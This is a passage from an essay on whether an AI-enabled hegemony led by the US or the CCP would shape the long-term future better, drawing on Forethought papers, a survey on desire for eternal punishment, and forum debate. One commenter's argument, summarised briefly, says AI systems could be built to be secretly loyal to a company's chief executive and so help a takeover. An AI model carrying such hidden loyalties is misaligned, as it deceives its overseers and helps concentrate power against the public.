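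The argument's last step depends on how much worse a pleasant future could be than the best one. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think the gap could be enormous. In an earlier essay they argued for "no easy eutopia", the view that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value that people could achieve. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they start from that view and ask whether people might reach such a future anyway. They compare reaching it to sailing to a small and distant island.

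A very good future is a narrow target because people would have to answer many questions correctly, including how to treat digital minds, whether it is good to create more happy people, and what happiness consists of. Some of those affected could not advocate for themselves. Women and workers won rights partly by organising, but chickens can't organise, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained about serving others. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 percent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

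It doesn't follow that the choice of hegemon matters enormously. Suppose that a liberal hegemon had a 10 percent chance of reaching the target and the CCP had a 2 percent chance. If only reaching the target counted, the liberal hegemon would be five times as valuable, but it would still have a 90 percent chance of missing. A narrower target would make it more likely that both would miss.

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Most people would be delighted to live in today's world with all its harm and pain removed, yet even that world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

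### Would a dictator find it anyway?

The hegemon's starting values would matter much less if good advice led every ruler to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this. On this view, even a global dictator could have a good chance of producing a great future, because he would work out what was truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

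Forethought's essay gives several reasons for doubt. One is that people with different moral views agree today about health and wealth mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure above all and someone who values getting what one wants will start to build different worlds. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

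Some agreement also comes from pressure. The American government put intense pressure on Mormons over polygamy, and in 1890 the president of their church announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A hegemon would face no such pressure to change its own odd beliefs, so they could persist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue from the nature of morality. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, they may be so alien that a ruler who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, nothing draws rulers with different starting points towards the same conclusion. The first claim is partly a guess, since nobody knows what such truths would look like. The second is stronger, because two people can correct all their factual errors and still want different things.

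A ruler might also never ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and want advice on how to achieve their goals. With a superintelligent adviser, a Chinese leader would presumably ask how to achieve national rejuvenation, and an American president would probably ask how to achieve national greatness.

Wealth might make rulers more generous, since there is a limit to how much of it anyone can enjoy. But billionaires give away little of what they could earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they donate about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of the roughly $800 billion their combined wealth could earn. Even so, 6 percent of all the resources beyond Earth would be an enormous amount to give away.

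The authors put more hope in trade. A collector who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a small share of the world's money, because other owners care less about them. People with different moral aims could make similar bargains that give each group nearly everything it wants. For example, those who wanted an ordinary utopia could take the Milky Way, and a smaller group with more expansive aims could take the other galaxies.

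But people can trade only if they own something. A hegemon that kept all of space for itself would leave everyone else with almost nothing to offer, even if it treated their governments well. This is a reason to fear sole control by any country, including a liberal one. It also means that a hegemon with poor values could do less long-term damage than one with better values, if it let others own a large share of space.

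### Who would create a hell?

Trade also requires partners who will compromise. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that ideological fanatics probably won't. It defines them by absolute certainty, hatred of a supposedly evil out-group and willingness to use any means, and says they tend to see compromise as betrayal and further reflection as heresy. A comment on the paper contrasts them with "pure conquerors", who want only power. Pure conquerors might still bargain or change their minds, and they would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever.

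One argument in the debate about China is that liberal societies produce better moral ideas. A critic raised fanaticism in response, objecting that belief in eternal punishment is also more prominent in the West. Researchers had already surveyed 3,082 adults online in six countries to test how many people would want such punishment. They kept the 1,084 who met their standards, which included passing attention checks.

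Respondents counted as consistent endorsers only if they agreed with a statement such as that people should create hell for the evil "if hell didn't exist", chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

| Statement | United States, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
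| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

One of the researchers summarised the results as about 16 to 19 percent in China and 10 to 14 percent in the United States. If they are right, they count against a Chinese-led future, even though most people in China are not religious.

A sceptic noticed that, in one set of results, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers explained that this set included people who had failed the attention checks. Among those who had passed, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10 percent or more. The sceptic replied that if so many people in China had answered carelessly, the remaining answers might be less reliable too. The researchers said their main results were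 much the same without the attention checks.

Random clicking is a poor explanation for the Chinese figure because it should have lowered it. Three of the first question's seven possible answers counted as agreement, and "forever" was one of eleven options, so someone answering at random would qualify about 4 percent of the time (3/7 × 1/11). A habit of choosing the most extreme option would have raised the figure, and such habits can differ between countries. Translation may also have changed the meaning of the questions, and the samples did not represent whole populations.

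The survey is even weaker evidence about rulers, because general secretaries and presidents are not a random sample of their populations, and nothing in CCP doctrine calls for eternal punishment. The survey's more useful finding may be that some people in every country sampled seemed to want eternal punishment. That is a reason to worry about giving unchecked power to any one person, from any country.

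### Would an American victory be much better?

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (April 2025), Tomás B. asked whether anyone had justified the assumption that AI under American control would be better than AI under the CCP. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, wanted to know what life under each would be like for a foreigner. The post drew 87 comments.

Several commenters doubted that America's political system would survive if the country achieved AI dominance. One of them, sanyer, argued that checks and balances could not restrain whoever controlled a superintelligence, a view similar to Katzke and Futerman's. Another commenter replied that a secret takeover would need many engineers willing to do something plainly evil. Sanyer answered that AI systems could do the engineers' work and make later systems secretly loyal to a company's chief executive.

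Other commenters thought that individuals matter more than countries. One pointed out that the upstart company that released its model openly was Chinese, although China is hardly more libertarian than the United States. Rulers can also differ greatly within one party, as Mao and Deng did. Large groups average out some of these differences, and a hundred random Americans writing rules for an AI would probably care more about self-determination than a hundred random Chinese people would, but neither country would choose the people who write the rules at random.

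Mitchell Porter made the most radical argument, that superintelligence would make all human political systems look alike. The *Communist Manifesto* and the *Federalist Papers* don't account for agents with godlike power. Porter found it hard to predict from a country's institutions what kind of superintelligence it would produce, and thought that accidents of culture and personality might matter more. This is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't show that the two outcomes would be equally good, because the people who train the AI would still have grown up under one system or the other.

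When the debate resumed in June 2026, sceptics added that foreigners have little reason to expect a generous share of what American AI produces, because the United States has had the world's largest economy for decades without sharing its wealth evenly. Some in the earlier debate had expected the CCP to share more, but Jackson Wagner replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and tends to prefer investing in industry and the military to helping consumers.

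The best replies in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* concern the years before anyone has decisive control. Erich Grunewald argued that the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in China, where the state controls the media and suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. In the United States, judges, journalists and voters might also stop someone using early AI to seize power. Wagner added that American voters would have a few chances to change direction before anything became permanent, while China might have none.

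These advantages are real but temporary. An election can remove or install a dangerous leader, but not once the army obeys a single person. Their value therefore depends on how long the transition lasts. The United States will hold at least two presidential elections if it takes ten years, but may hold none if it takes one. Grunewald also noted that people rarely choose directly between American and Chinese AI. More often, they are choosing whether China reaches the same point three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after.

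One commenter, Ben, separated how good a country's values are from how eager it is to spread them. Ben found American ideals more attractive, but thought that Americans regard them as universal truths, whereas a Chinese AI might let foreigners keep philosophies it considers inferior. That would make world domination more likely under an American AI, and the United States has overthrown foreign governments before. A power that spread the freedom to disagree would do less lasting harm than one that spread a fixed doctrine, but only if it let people use that freedom to oppose it.

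### An illustration

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a hegemon's treatment of other states affects the long-term future. Score each outcome as a fraction of the best future people could achieve: 0.2 if the hegemon imposes its values, 0.35 under a tributary order and 0.5 under non-interference. Someone who expects an intrusive hegemon might give these outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected value is then

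0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.335

Someone who expects a more restrained hegemon might use probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which give

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41

The restrained hegemon's result is 0.075 higher, or about 22 percent. The scores are high by MacAskill's standards. Dividing them all by five would bring the two results to 0.067 and 0.082, within his range of 5 to 10 percent, and shrink the gap to 0.015.

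So far the calculation has included only value on Earth. Now suppose that most value lies beyond Earth, and that the hegemon controls all of it and scores 0.3 there regardless of how it treats other governments.

| Share of value on Earth | Intrusive hegemon | Restrained hegemon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.335 | 0.410 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.3035 | 0.3110 | 0.0075 |
| 1% | 0.30035 | 0.30110 | 0.00075 |

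In the last row, the hegemon's conduct towards other states hardly affects the result. Raising the hegemon's score beyond Earth from 0.3 to 0.31 would add 0.0099, about thirteen times the difference between the two forecasts. But the first row would still be the one that matters for the eight billion people now alive.

The calculation also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A 1 percent chance of a future worth −5, in which a fanatic built a hell, would lower either total by about 0.05. That is two-thirds of the gap in the first row, so even doubtful evidence about the desire to punish deserves some attention.

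The assumption that all three outcomes have the same score beyond Earth may be wrong too. A ruler who leaves other countries alone may be more willing to let them settle space, where they could try out different values and trade with one another. Suppose this raised the score beyond Earth from 0.3 to 0.5 under non-interference and left the other two outcomes unchanged. With 99 percent of value beyond Earth, the totals would be about 0.34 for the intrusive hegemon and 0.40 for the restrained one. The gap would return to 0.06, and nearly all of it would come from what the hegemon let other countries do in space.
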